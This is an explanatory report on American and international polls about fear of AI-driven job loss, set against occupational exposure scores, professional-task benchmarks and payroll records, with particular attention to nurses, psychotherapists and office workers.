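# Fear of losing professional and care jobs to AI, and what labour data show

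## Public fear of AI job loss and the terms used to check it

Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images or speech on request. The best-known examples are chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on large language models, programs that learn to write by predicting the next word across enormous amounts of text. Earlier automation mostly affected factory and clerical work. Generative AI handles language, which makes up most of the work of lawyers and accountants and a good part of care work. Nurses write notes, phone patients and explain treatments, and psychotherapists (here, anyone licensed to give talking therapy, including psychologists, counsellors, clinical social workers and family therapists) work almost entirely by conversation. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, most Americans have come to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and some nurses and therapists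 now fear losing theirs.

Opinion polls measure whether people expect AI to take jobs. Economists use records of employment, pay and training to find out whether jobs are disappearing, and their findings may differ from what people expect.

### Jobs in general

In June 2026 the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan US polling organisation, asked 3,488 American adults whether AI would lead to more jobs in the country, fewer jobs, or not much difference over the next 20 years. Most (71%) expected fewer jobs, up from 64% two years earlier, while 5% expected more, 10% expected little difference, and 14% chose "not sure" (Pew Research Center, 2026). *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) breaks the figures down by age.

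| Age | Expected fewer jobs, 2024 | Expected fewer jobs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% | 73% |
| 30–49 | 66% | 74% |
| 50–64 | 69% | 72% |
| 65 and over | 58% | 63% |

People under 30 used to worry less than middle-aged people, but they now worry about as much. The share of under-30s who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life has also risen, from 39% in 2024 to 55% now. The 71% from Pew's jobs question shows only the direction of change people expect, because someone who expects AI to remove 1% of jobs by 2046 gives the same answer as someone who expects it to remove half.

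A larger and newer poll, conducted by the news site Axios and the polling firm CivicScience from October 1 to 26, 2026, had similar results. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the more than 7,300 US adults surveyed expect AI to speed up the economy without adding jobs. Overall sentiment was 42 on a scale from 0 to 100. *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), a survey from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that Americans' worries go beyond pay to a fear that AI will take much of the meaning out of work.

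Outside the United States the picture is similar but milder. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert et al., 2026) describes pessimism about jobs and economic inequality in Pew's survey of 37 countries. The US was the third most pessimistic, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026). In Ipsos's international Predictions Survey for 2026, 67% expected AI to cause widespread job losses in their country within the year (Ipsos iSay, *Is Your Boss an Algorithm?*, 2026). The samples differ, but the shares are oddly similar given that Pew asked about the next 20 years and Ipsos about one. Many respondents may be expressing an attitude to AI more than a forecast for a specific period.

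### A person's own job

Far fewer people fear losing their own job to AI than expect it to reduce job opportunities overall. Quinnipiac University asked 1,397 US adults about both, about a year after an earlier round in April 2025. TechSpot reported that 70% expected fewer job opportunities and 30% feared that their own job might become obsolete.

The measured level of personal fear depends on the question's wording. Reuters and Ipsos asked about the whole household in a six-day US survey that ended on June 9, 2026, according to Europe Sun's *Reuters/Ipsos poll finds growing anxiety over AI adoption*. Konduparty reports that 53% worried AI could put them or another member of their household out of work, 37% did not, and 10% were unsure or gave no answer. A household may have two or three earners, so this share has to be higher than the share worried about a single job.

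In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) reported that 27% of US workers told Gallup they worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year. Gallup has asked this question in its August Work and Education poll, which in 2026 reached 1,200 adults by telephone, 507 of them employed (Gallup, 2026). Gallup gives a margin of error of plus or minus four points for all 1,200. For 507 people the margin is about six points, so a seven-point rise between two polls of this size is near the edge of what chance could produce. Gallup found a larger shift, and one that matters more for the professions, in the two years to August 2023, when worry rose from 8% to 20% among college-educated workers but stayed at 24% among workers without a degree.

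The share drops when Gallup asks workers how likely technology is to eliminate their job within a set period. In February 2026 about 18% thought this likely within five years, up from 15% in 2025, LatestLY reported. In most Gallup surveys between 2023 and early 2026, only 3% to 4% called it *very* likely. Frequent users of AI feared replacement more than other workers did, except where their employer had well-structured management. Sanders (2026), covering the February poll for the Associated Press, reported that many non-users prefer to work without AI, object to it on ethical grounds or worry about the privacy of their data.

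Polls also differ in whom they count. In Verasight's *About one in four Americans worry AI could take their job*, 23% of 1,000 US adults said around New Year 2026 that they were very or somewhat concerned about AI taking their job that year. But 28% of the sample did not work, and the share comes to 32% among those who did.

An annual survey of more than 60,000 people in 61 countries, fielded between October 2025 and January 2026, found that 36% worried AI could replace their job and 46% did not, according to The Express Tribune's *AI job fears vary across regions*. Excluding the 14% who were outside the workforce raises the worried share to about 42%. S&P Global (2026) found higher figures with a looser question, whether AI *might* replace the respondent's job. About half of adults online agreed in China and the US, and two-thirds in South Korea and India. In a European Commission survey,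 fear of displacement was highest among younger, poorer and less-educated workers, according to The Next Web's *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (2026).

Income and race divide American workers in a similar way. NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* (2026) describes a survey that Ipsos ran from June 11 to 16, 2026, on a panel recruited by random sampling, for the Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive economic-policy group. Two-thirds of workers expected AI to make work worse "by eliminating jobs and putting greater pressure on workers". This wording combines two fears in one answer, which inflates both. The same workers were less worried about their own jobs. Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026) reports that 10% of workers earning under $50,000 thought AI would replace their job, against 5% of high earners,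 as did 12% of Black workers, against 4% of white workers.

People are more likely to expect AI to reduce jobs overall than to fear for their own. Center for Growth and Opportunity's *A new poll reveals what Americans fear about AI taking their jobs* suggests that people know the complications of their own work but overlook them when they think about "jobs" in general. That may be so, but the two answers are also consistent. If everyone in a country believed that AI would remove one job in five, everyone would expect fewer jobs, but only the fifth who thought themselves most at risk would need to fear for their own. The time horizons also differ. A 60-year-old worker can expect heavy job losses by 2046 without fearing for their own job, because they expect to have retired by then.

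The American Psychological Association (APA), the main professional body of US psychologists, sponsors a yearly survey of workers in all fields. For the 2025 survey, the Harris Poll questioned 2,017 employed adults online between March 26 and April 4. *Worker attitudes toward AI, technology, job security, and retraining* (Chan and Stolle, 2025) reports that 38% worried AI might make some or all of their job duties obsolete. This figure recurs in discussions of therapists, but it describes workers in general, not psychologists. Because the statement covers "some or all" duties, a person who expects to lose one tedious duty can agree with it as readily as a person who expects dismissal. Middle managers worried most (43%) and senior managers least (29%); among workers with a disability the share was 53%. The overall share was also 38% in April 2023, when APA surveyed 2,515 workers. About 60%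 of the 2025 respondents trusted their employer to retrain them if AI replaced their duties.

About one in fifty US workers is a registered nurse, so a sample of about 2,000 workers would include only about 40, too few to draw conclusions about nursing. Unions and professional bodies have surveyed nurses and psychologists separately.

### Work that people want to keep human

Whether AI can do a job is a different question from whether people would accept AI doing it. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School tried to separate the two in *Performance or Principle*, a working paper of October 2025. They surveyed 2,357 US adults about 940 occupations, using titles and descriptions from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Each person rated ten occupations chosen at random, for a total of 23,570 ratings.

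*Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026) describes two rounds of ratings. In the first, people said whether AI, with its current abilities, should assist workers in an occupation's core tasks, and whether it should fully automate those tasks. In the second, they answered the same questions about an imagined AI that outperforms humans at the tasks and costs much less. Objections that disappear in the second round were about AI's performance, while those that remain must have another basis.

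A majority of raters supported full automation in 30% of occupations with current AI, and in 58% with the imagined AI. They considered about 12% of occupations off-limits however capable AI became. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* lists clergy, childcare workers and therapists among these occupations, and caregiving and emotional labour among their shared features. AI is highly capable of school psychologists' work, but people morally object to automating it. For cashiers, public acceptance of automation exceeds what AI can yet do.

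Friis and Riley measured moral objection to automating jobs with seven statements, such as "No matter how advanced AI becomes, this job should remain off-limits to machines", which people scored from 1 to 7. They classified an occupation as morally repugnant to automate when the entire 95% confidence interval around its average score lay above the neutral 4. Occupations had only about 25 raters each on average, so the intervals are wide and the classification of any single occupation is less certain than the overall pattern.

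Other work supports the idea that a minority of objections to AI would persist despite contrary evidence. In the two studies of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, most participants did not oppose AI, but most of those who did would have kept their view even if it proved beneficial. The essay *What will remain for people to do* makes a related economic argument that even if machines did everything more productively, paid work would survive where people prefer a human process or believe that a human has to exercise moral judgment.

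This gives therapists some reassurance, but less than it seems to, because respondents were giving opinions about an imagined system. They were not choosing between a human therapist with a fee and a waiting list and a cheap program available immediately, nor were they hospital managers or insurers deciding what to fund. Friis and Riley also asked about the core tasks of an occupation as a whole, whereas Downes and colleagues found in interviews with academics and communications professionals that people judge the use of AI task by task. One lecturer accepted AI for finding the key points of a lecture but not for writing the lecture. People who reject an AI therapist may not object to software that writes the session notes or decides who gets the first appointment.

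### Company leaders' forecasts and current abilities

Heads of AI companies have also made forecasts, some much darker than the public's. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. He repeated the one-half figure in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, publicly disagreed with Amodei in June 2025. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson in September 2025 that AI would take over much of the customer support done by phone and computer, but that nursing would change less because patients want a person with them.

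In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who then worked part-time at Google, advised people to stop training radiologists because he expected software to read scans better than they did within five years. In May 2025 he told the *New York Times* that this remark had been too broad and that he had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

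By late 2026 the strongest AI systems work as agents, which plan a series of steps towards a goal and carry them out on a computer. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They can draft reports, summarise records and hold spoken conversations, but they still make errors, and a chatbot cannot wash, lift or inject a patient. Many workplaces make little use of these systems. In the Groundwork Collaborative's survey, 54% of white-collar workers used AI at work at least monthly, compared with 21% of blue-collar workers. About half of the workers in Gallup's February poll used it once a year or never.

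### Exposure, displacement and demand

Economists use a few terms to describe how AI's abilities might lead to job loss. *Occupational exposure* is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, not a forecast of job loss. Suppose a hospital buys software that drafts a nurse's discharge notes. If the nurse corrects and signs the draft, that is *complementary use*, because AI helps a worker who still does the task. If the hospital instead has a voice agent make follow-up calls that nurses used to make, that is *automating use*. Both raise nursing's exposure score, but neither determines how many nurses the hospital will employ next year.

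*Displacement* is the loss of jobs, or of openings for new workers, because AI does the work. It can happen without dismissals. An employer that stops replacing workers who resign, retire or reach the end of a contract shrinks its staff and leaves fewer openings for newcomers, while its remaining employees feel safe.

*Labour demand* is how many workers employers want, and *labour supply* is how many people want or train to do the work. The number of young therapists could fall because clinics hire fewer of them or because students who have read the forecasts choose another career. In the second case, the fear itself would have reduced employment.

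Headcount need not fall even where AI saves time on every patient. The number of staff a service needs equals the number of patients times the hours each patient takes, divided by the hours each worker can provide. A clinic with 1,000 patients a month, five hours of nursing per patient, and nurses who each provide 125 hours a month needs 40 nurses. If AI cuts the time per patient by 20%, to four hours, the clinic needs 32 nurses for the same 1,000 patients, but it still needs 40 if it treats 1,250.

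| Patients a month | Hours per patient | Total hours | Nurses needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 4,000 | 32 |
| 1,100 | 4 | 4,400 | about 35 |
| 1,250 | 4 | 5,000 | 40 |

If AI saves 20% of nursing time per patient, a clinic with a fixed number of patients needs 20% fewer nurses. If the clinic sees 25% more patients, it needs as many nurses as before. In general, if AI saves a share *s* of the time per patient, patient numbers must grow by *s* ÷ (1 − *s*) to keep headcount level. A 10% saving requires about 11% more patients, and a 50% saving requires twice as many.

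Whether time saved by AI reduces nursing jobs depends largely on total spending on care. Suppose that nurses' time is a clinic's only cost and that the clinic passes on the whole saving, cutting the price per patient from $100 to $80. The clinic would then need 1,250 patients instead of 1,000 to bring in the same $100,000. If total spending and wages stay the same, so does the number of nurses. A clinic with a long waiting list could fill the freed hours at once if somebody paid for the extra visits, but in health care the payer is often an insurer or a government with a fixed budget. The clinic might instead use the freed hours to give each patient more attention, which would leave staffing unchanged.

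### Records for checking the fear

Four sorts of record carry most of the evidence on jobs, and each leaves something out.

| Record | What researchers can read from it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll data from firms that process wages | Monthly headcount and pay, by employer, age and job title | The self-employed; employers that use another processor; the reason a job ended |
| Household surveys, such as the US Current Population Survey of about 60,000 households a month | Unemployment, self-employment, and the occupation people report | Reliable figures for small groups, such as therapists under 25 |
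| Administrative records, such as tax, unemployment-insurance and licence files | Nearly every worker covered, often followed for years | Recent months; in most US states' insurance files, the occupation |
| Applications and enrolment at colleges | How many people want to train for a field, years before they enter it | Whether employers would have hired them; the part that fees, pay or visa rules played |

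Payroll data leave out many psychotherapists because they are self-employed in private practice. Nurses mostly work for hospitals and clinics, so the data cover them better.

Researchers also ask employers directly. S&P Global's *The AI and labor landscape 2026* (2026) reports results from a special survey for its purchasing managers' index, a monthly questionnaire to private firms. The survey found that firms adopt AI mainly to raise productivity, not to cut staff. Yet the share reporting job losses from AI over the past 12 months exceeded the share reporting gains by five percentage points. This figure counts firms, not workers, so a small firm that let one person go counts as much as one that hired fifty. It also relies on managers' own view of the cause, and they may prefer to attribute cuts to AI rather than weak sales.

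Cause is hard to establish from any of these sources because payroll records don't show whether AI replaced a worker. Economists therefore compare jobs that are more and less exposed to AI. The *kept-pace shortfall* is how far employment in exposed jobs falls below the level it would have reached had it grown as fast as employment in less exposed jobs. If less exposed jobs grow from 100 to 110 and exposed jobs from 100 to 102, the shortfall is 8 out of 110, or about 7%, even though exposed employment has risen and perhaps nobody has lost a job. The 19% shortfall that researchers report for young US workers in exposed jobs is of this kind. It would measure displacement only if the two groups of jobs would have grown at the same rate without AI. A slump in hiring at technology firms for other reasons would break that assumption.

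## How exposed nurses, therapists and office workers are by published scores

Since ChatGPT appeared, researchers have published several measures of how exposed each occupation is to AI. Their scores agree on some jobs and differ widely on others. All of them rely on O\*NET, which describes each occupation by its tasks, broader work activities common to many occupations, and the abilities it requires, such as speaking clearly or keeping a steady hand. A score's meaning depends on which of these descriptions the researchers compared with AI and how they decided whether AI could do the work.

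### Rating an occupation's tasks

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, produced the score that most later studies use. Three of the four authors were affiliated with OpenAI. For each of O\*NET's 19,265 tasks, across 1,016 occupations, they assessed whether access to a large language model would cut the time a worker needs by at least half with no loss of quality. Quality counted as equal if the person receiving the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. Raters gave each task one of three ratings.

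| Rating | Meaning | Weight in the score |
|---|---|---|
| No exposure | The model saves little time, or the work gets worse | 0 |
| Direct exposure | A chatbot such as ChatGPT could halve the time by itself | 1 |
| Exposure with added software | Software built around the model could halve the time, but the chatbot alone could not | 0.5 |

Software of this kind might pull a patient's test results from hospital records so that the model can draft a letter to the family doctor.

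An occupation might have ten equally important tasks. A chatbot alone could halve the time for two of them, added software could do so for four more, and neither helps with the rest. The score is (2 + 0.5 × 4) / 10 = 0.4. Eloundou and colleagues also published a low version, which counts only direct exposure and gives 0.2 here, and a high version, which counts all six tasks in full and gives 0.6. They chose the weight of one half, rather than measuring it, to allow for the extra investment that software needs.

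A score of 0.4 does not mean that AI saves 40% of the worker's time. If the ten tasks take equally long and AI exactly halves the time for the six it helps with, the worker saves 10% of the day before the software exists and 30% afterwards. O\*NET also marks some tasks as core and others as supplemental, and core tasks count double in the score. In the example, the score rises to 0.5 if the six tasks that AI speeds up are core and the other four are supplemental, and falls to about 0.29 if the reverse is true.

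Contractors who had reviewed the output of earlier GPT models did much of the rating. The researchers rated the activities that plainly need physical skill, and an early version of GPT-4 rated every task separately. The human raters knew language models better than they knew the jobs, and they mostly could not see which occupation an activity belonged to. Human raters and GPT-4 agreed on about 81% of tasks when the only question was whether a chatbot alone would halve the time a task takes. But each rated roughly 15% of tasks as directly exposed, so they would have agreed on about 75% by chance. The correlation between their ratings was only 0.22, and 0.59 for the version with half weights. The two sets of ratings were closer when averaged over all the tasks in an occupation.

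Eloundou and colleagues noticed that both human raters and GPT-4 tended to have difficulty rating tasks where a rule or custom calls for human oversight, judgment or empathy, such as counselling. Counselling is most of a therapist's job, so a therapist's score on this measure depends heavily on how the raters resolved a question that the test did not settle.

The average occupation's exposure score was 0.30 when rated by humans and 0.34 when rated by GPT-4. About 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with at least half. Scores were higher for occupations that depend on writing and programming, and lower for those that depend on science and critical thinking. Researchers now use the scores mainly to sort occupations into more and less exposed groups, as in studies of young workers' payroll records.

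### Rating the abilities a job needs

In *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023) scored occupations by the abilities they require instead of the tasks they involve. They had earlier surveyed online workers on how closely each of ten AI applications, including image recognition, translation and language modelling, relates to each of 52 human abilities. For the 2023 score they kept only the answers about language modelling. An occupation's score is the average of those answers over the 52 abilities, weighted by how prevalent and important each ability is in the job.

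Suppose a job needs only two abilities, speaking and a steady hand, and their relatedness to language modelling is rated 0.9 and 0.1 respectively. If speaking has 80% of the weight, the job scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If the steady hand has 80%, the job scores 0.26. The published scores use a different scale, centred near the average occupation, so a negative score means below-average exposure.

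This procedure gives a high score to an occupation that consists of talk because language models also produce talk, but nobody judged whether a model can do the job's work. Felten and colleagues chose the word "exposure" because it leaves open whether AI would replace the worker or help. Telemarketers ranked highest, and the researchers could imagine either a bot making the calls or a program prompting a human caller. Dropping the nine other AI applications hardly changed the ranking (the old and new scores correlate at 0.98), which suggests that the method mostly separates jobs done by talking, reading and reasoning from jobs done by hand.

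### Counting what people use chatbots for

*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, analysed 200,000 anonymised US conversations with Bing Copilot, a free public chatbot, from January to September 2024. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, matched each conversation to O\*NET's list of 332 work activities, once for what the user wanted and once for what the AI did. When somebody asks for help with a faulty computer, the user's activity is resolving computer problems, while the AI's is advising others on technology. The two sets of activities did not overlap in 40% of conversations.

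The researchers then add up a value for each of an occupation's activities, counting only those that make up at least 0.05% of Copilot use. Each value is the product of three numbers: the activity's importance in the job, the share of conversations in which Copilot completed the user's task, and the share in which Copilot showed that it could handle at least a moderate part of that kind of work. An activity that makes up 30% of a job, with a completion rate of 80% and adequate scope in half of the conversations, adds 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.12. Multiplying keeps the totals low, and even media and communication workers, the highest-scoring group, reach only 0.38. The scores can therefore be used to compare exposure between jobs, but they don't measure what share of a job AI can do.

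Across occupations, weighted by employment, these scores have a correlation of 0.73 with the 2023 task ratings. This fairly close match gives some support to both methods, which have little in common. But conversations are hard to classify. Three of the researchers checked a sample by hand, and they agreed only moderately with GPT-4o and not much better with one another.

### Separating automating from complementary use

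Anthropic was the third company to publish a score. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) call it *observed exposure* in *Labor market impacts of AI*. It is the only one of these measures designed to give automating use more weight than complementary use. It draws on the Anthropic Economic Index, the company's continuing study of how people use Claude.

The index sorts conversations by how the person and the model divide the work. It counts a conversation as automation if the user hands over a whole task, or only pastes back error messages until the model gets it right. It counts a conversation as augmentation, or complementary use, if the user revises a draft with the model, asks it to explain something, or has it check work already done. Requests that a company's own software sends to Claude, with no person in the conversation, shift a task's weight towards automation.

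A task counts towards observed exposure only if the 2023 ratings mark it as feasible and enough work-related use of it appears in Claude's records. Automated use gets full weight and augmentation gets half. A job's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each.

A simplified job might have four tasks of equal length. Claude does the first automatically and helps a person with the second. The third is feasible for a chatbot, but hardly anybody uses Claude for it, and the fourth is physical. Anthropic's measure, observed exposure, is (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.375, whereas the 2023 task-rating method gives 0.75 if a chatbot alone could halve the time for the first three. Meng and Chen (2026) point out in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* that the weight of one half, used in both methods, stands for missing software in the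 2023 ratings and for a human still doing the task in Anthropic's measure. They add that Anthropic's measure is not independent evidence, because it uses the older ratings as a filter.

People use AI for far less work than raters judged feasible. The raters considered 94% of the work in computing and mathematical occupations, and 90% in office and administrative jobs, to be within reach of language models, but Claude's records covered only 33% of computing and mathematical work. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives and then data entry keyers, at 67%. Observed exposure was zero for 30% of workers, because their tasks hardly appeared in the data. In a health care example from Anthropic, the 2023 raters judged that a chatbot alone could speed up authorising drug refills and giving prescription information to pharmacies,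 but Anthropic had not seen anyone use Claude for this.

### Therapists, nurses and office workers compared

Felten and colleagues scored nearly 800 individual occupations. The right-hand column gives average scores for groups of related jobs, as published in Microsoft's paper.

| Occupation | Felten and colleagues: score and rank | Tomlinson and colleagues: score of the group it belongs to |
|---|---|---|
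| Clinical, counselling and school psychologists | 1.63 (20th) | 0.26 (social scientists) |
| Mental health counsellors | 1.54 (31st) | 0.25 (counsellors and social workers) |
| Software developers, systems | 1.17 (141st) | 0.29 (computer occupations) |
| Software developers, applications | 0.88 (211th) | 0.29 (computer occupations) |
| Customer service representatives | 1.08 (163rd) | 0.33 (information and record clerks) |
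| Registered nurses | 0.27 (328th) | 0.13 (practitioners who diagnose or treat) |
| Nursing assistants | −0.52 (477th) | 0.04 (home health aides and nursing assistants) |

Psychologists rank above lawyers, accountants and every kind of software developer on the ability-based score. Marriage and family therapists (44th) and mental health social workers (112th) also rank above the developers. The order is reversed in the Copilot data, where customer service and computing jobs score highest of the occupations in the table. Counsellors score 0.25, the same as general office support workers, which is still in the top fifth of Microsoft's 94 groups. Microsoft's list of the 20 most exposed individual occupations, reprinted in the Australian Computer Society's magazine Information Age, has customer service representatives in sixth place and includes no nurses or therapists.

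Much of the disagreement comes from how each team decided whether AI can do a therapist's work. The ability-based score counts therapists as exposed because they talk and listen for a living. The Copilot score also requires that people have used the chatbot for similar activities and that it completed them. Some of those people may have wanted comfort or personal advice, since anybody could use Copilot free. Anthropic counts only work-related use, so a person who talks to Claude every evening about a divorce adds nothing to therapists' observed exposure. Yet if chatbots ever do take work from therapists, it may well be because people like this never book a first appointment. A low score based on work-related use would not then show that therapists' jobs are safe. None of the scores measures how well a chatbot treats depression or anxiety, which takes clinical trials.

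Registered nurses rank a little above the middle of the ability-based list, because they talk to patients and write notes as well as lifting and injecting. The Copilot score for their group is less than half that for clerks. Nursing assistants, who wash, feed and move patients, rank near the bottom on both measures. A chatbot can explain how to set up and monitor ventilators, catheters and central lines, which O\*NET lists as a task for acute care nurses, but a person still has to do it.

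The scores for nurses agree partly because each team assumed that language software cannot do physical work. Tomlinson and colleagues also removed physical tasks from their count of what the AI itself does. Their group for registered nurses includes doctors, pharmacists and other clinicians, so 0.13 is an average over very different jobs. Other evidence also suggests that nurses' scores are unreliable. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Yin and colleagues gave the 2023 rating instructions to three newer models, ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. The average exposure from one model was 3.6 times the average from another. The models' ratings were similar for purely physical and purely verbal work, and differed most for supervisors and for jobs that combine mental with physical work, such as registered nursing.

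Office workers, by contrast, score high on every measure. Secretaries and clerks have high exposure scores in both the task ratings and the Copilot data, and two of the top three occupations on Anthropic's list, customer service and data entry, are office jobs.

Lund and colleagues report that Frank and colleagues compared a decade of exposure measures and found them only weakly related, with some giving opposite results. No single score predicted unemployment risk well, but a weighted combination of five explained about 30% of the variation between occupations. One likely reason these measures agree less than Microsoft's scores and the 2023 ratings, which had a correlation of 0.73, is that some date from before ChatGPT and rated jobs for other kinds of software and machinery.

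The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) took the same approach in August 2026 when it put every occupation into one of four bands, from low to very high. According to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, BLS converted each score to a percentile rank to put all the measures on the same scale. It then took the median rank from three theoretical measures, including the ability scores and the 2023 task ratings, and a separate median from the two records of use, Anthropic's and Microsoft's. A clustering program grouped the occupations by these two medians. The method separates what AI might do from what people have used it for, which is where psychologists and programmers differ. With only two records of use, though, the median is just the average of their ranks, so it hides any difference between them.

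### Tests on professional work

All the scores described so far depend on judgments or records of use. GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, tests AI models on the work itself. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work, and each task requires a finished product, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Other professionals from the same occupation then compare the model's version with the human expert's without knowing which is which.

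GDPval, the best-known test of AI on professional work, covers five care occupations: registered nurses, nurse practitioners, medical and health services managers, medical secretaries, and child, family and school social workers. It also covers software developers and customer service representatives. It leaves out psychologists, mental health counsellors and nursing assistants, so its scores don't measure how well AI does therapy.

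The best model in the first round, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in just under half of the comparisons. By December 2025 OpenAI was reporting about 71% for its GPT-5.2. Scores had been rising at a roughly steady rate, and the models on sale a year later are stronger still. OpenAI also found that models did better with more background on a task, more time to reason and better supporting software, so an employer's results will depend partly on how much it puts into the set-up.

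These results apply to the written part of a nurse's job. A model that drafts a care plan as well as an experienced nurse could save time on a ward, but GDPval cannot show whether it would notice that a patient has become confused since the morning. Win rates also count all losses equally, while a hospital would care much more about one dangerous dose in a hundred plans than about ten plans that read less well than the expert's.

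Another 2025 test, the Remote Labor Index, gave a much lower figure. Lund and colleagues describe how it set AI agents remote-work tasks drawn from real professional jobs. The best agents completed 2.5% of them to an acceptable standard. This is compatible with GDPval's results, because a model may write a good report from a complete brief and still fail at a project that needs many steps, several kinds of file and a finished product that a client would accept. Agents have improved a great deal since, so the 2.5% is useful mainly as a baseline.

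### What the scores leave out

Most of the scores describe older models. The 2023 raters pictured GPT-3.5 chatbots, which handled text only, and counted image tools only as added software. Their ratings also affect newer measures. Anthropic's measure leaves out any task the raters decided a language model could not speed up, however often people now use Claude for it. About 3% of the recorded use of Claude falls on such tasks. The Copilot data are from 2024, and Tomlinson and colleagues found that scores rose almost every month of their nine-month sample as people tried the chatbot on more kinds of work. For nurses and therapists, the most important ability missing from the scores is probably speech, since chatbots can now hold a spoken conversation over the phone.

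The scores don't account for law or liability, so a task scores the same whether or not the law requires a licensed person to do it. Anthropic lists legal limits, special software and the need for a human to check the result among the reasons why AI use lags behind what is feasible. For example, a chatbot could prepare a drug refill request in seconds, but a clinic that let it authorise the drug would still be liable if it made a mistake. The scores also leave out patients' wishes. Therapists were among the occupations that Friis and Riley's respondents would keep off-limits to AI, but therapists' scores would stay the same even if every patient agreed.

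Adding up tasks also hides how they depend on each other. Eloundou and colleagues wrote that if occupations cannot be broken down into tasks, their analysis "would largely be invalidated". A therapist's session notes, treatment plan and next question all depend on having listened to the client. Massenkoff and McCrory cite a model by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb in which a job is a series of tasks that must all succeed, so AI may have little effect on employment until it affects every task. For example, a nurse still has to be on the ward at night even if the paperwork takes half as long.

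Many readers took Microsoft's list for a ranking of jobs AI would eliminate, so the researchers published a follow-up, *Applicability vs. job displacement*, to explain the difference. Their original paper had already given the example of cash machines, which took over one of a bank teller's main tasks. The machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and the number of tellers rose.

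Demand for an occupation can affect whether its employment grows or shrinks more than exposure to AI does. BLS expects the US economy to add 5.9 million jobs between 2025 and 2035, according to Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026). Home health and personal care aides account for 847,300 of them, about one in seven. Registered nurses are also among the occupations with the largest gains, and nurse practitioners have the fastest growth. TechInformed reports that BLS expects employment to fall by 34% for word processors and typists and 26% for data entry keyers. Typing jobs were disappearing long before generative AI, so their decline is weak evidence that exposure reduces employment.

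Anthropic compared its scores with the previous set of these projections, for 2024 to 2034. For every ten points of observed exposure, projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower. A job with programmers' 75% exposure would therefore be projected to grow about 4.5 points less over the decade than one with none, which is small next to the gap between aides and typists. The 2023 task ratings showed no such relationship. Because the projections are forecasts, the weak link with observed exposure shows only some agreement between two sets of estimates.

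## US payroll records on young workers, 2021 to 2026

Exposure scores estimate what AI could do, but employment records are needed to find out whether employers now hire fewer people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, the Stanford University economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) combined the two. They used payroll records for millions of US workers to compare employment in more and less exposed occupations within each age group. Coal miners used canaries to warn of gas, and the title suggests that young workers in exposed jobs may be the first to feel an effect that later reaches others.

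The economists released the paper in August 2025 and last revised it on August 12, 2026, using data up to June 2026. Its main finding is that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the comparison group. In slides for the California Senate a month before that revision, Chandar (2026), in *AI and Labor Market Trends*, described the results as "Correlations, not causal".

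### The payroll sample

ADP, the largest payroll processor in the US, handles pay for firms that employ more than 26 million people. The economists kept only firms with records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026, because a firm joining or leaving ADP would otherwise look like a burst of hiring or firing. This left between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. They also used a smaller panel of firms going back to January 2018 to examine trends before ChatGPT.

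ADP sorts more than 7,000 job titles into standard occupations. The economists ranked these occupations by AI exposure, using GPT-4's version of the 2023 task ratings, and divided them into fifths. Each fifth has about the same number of occupations, but the number of workers differs greatly. In the similar sample behind the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, a public web page updated monthly, the most exposed fifth had 38.3% of all employment in November 2022 and the least exposed had 6.4%.

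About 30% of the payroll records had no job title. Where possible, the economists filled the gap with the same worker's title from an earlier or later month, and they dropped the rest. Filling the gaps affects the size of the result but not its direction. In June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth was 12% below its November 2022 level with the gaps filled and 8% below with them unfilled.

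Compared with the US workforce, the panel overrepresents large firms and manufacturers, underrepresents shops and restaurants, and includes hardly any firms with fewer than ten employees. It also overrepresents jobs exposed to AI. Among women aged 22 to 25, 66% worked in the two most exposed fifths of jobs in 2022, compared with 38% in the Current Population Survey. Employment in the panel grew by 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 3.1% for all US nonfarm payrolls, because the panel includes only firms that survived for more than five years.

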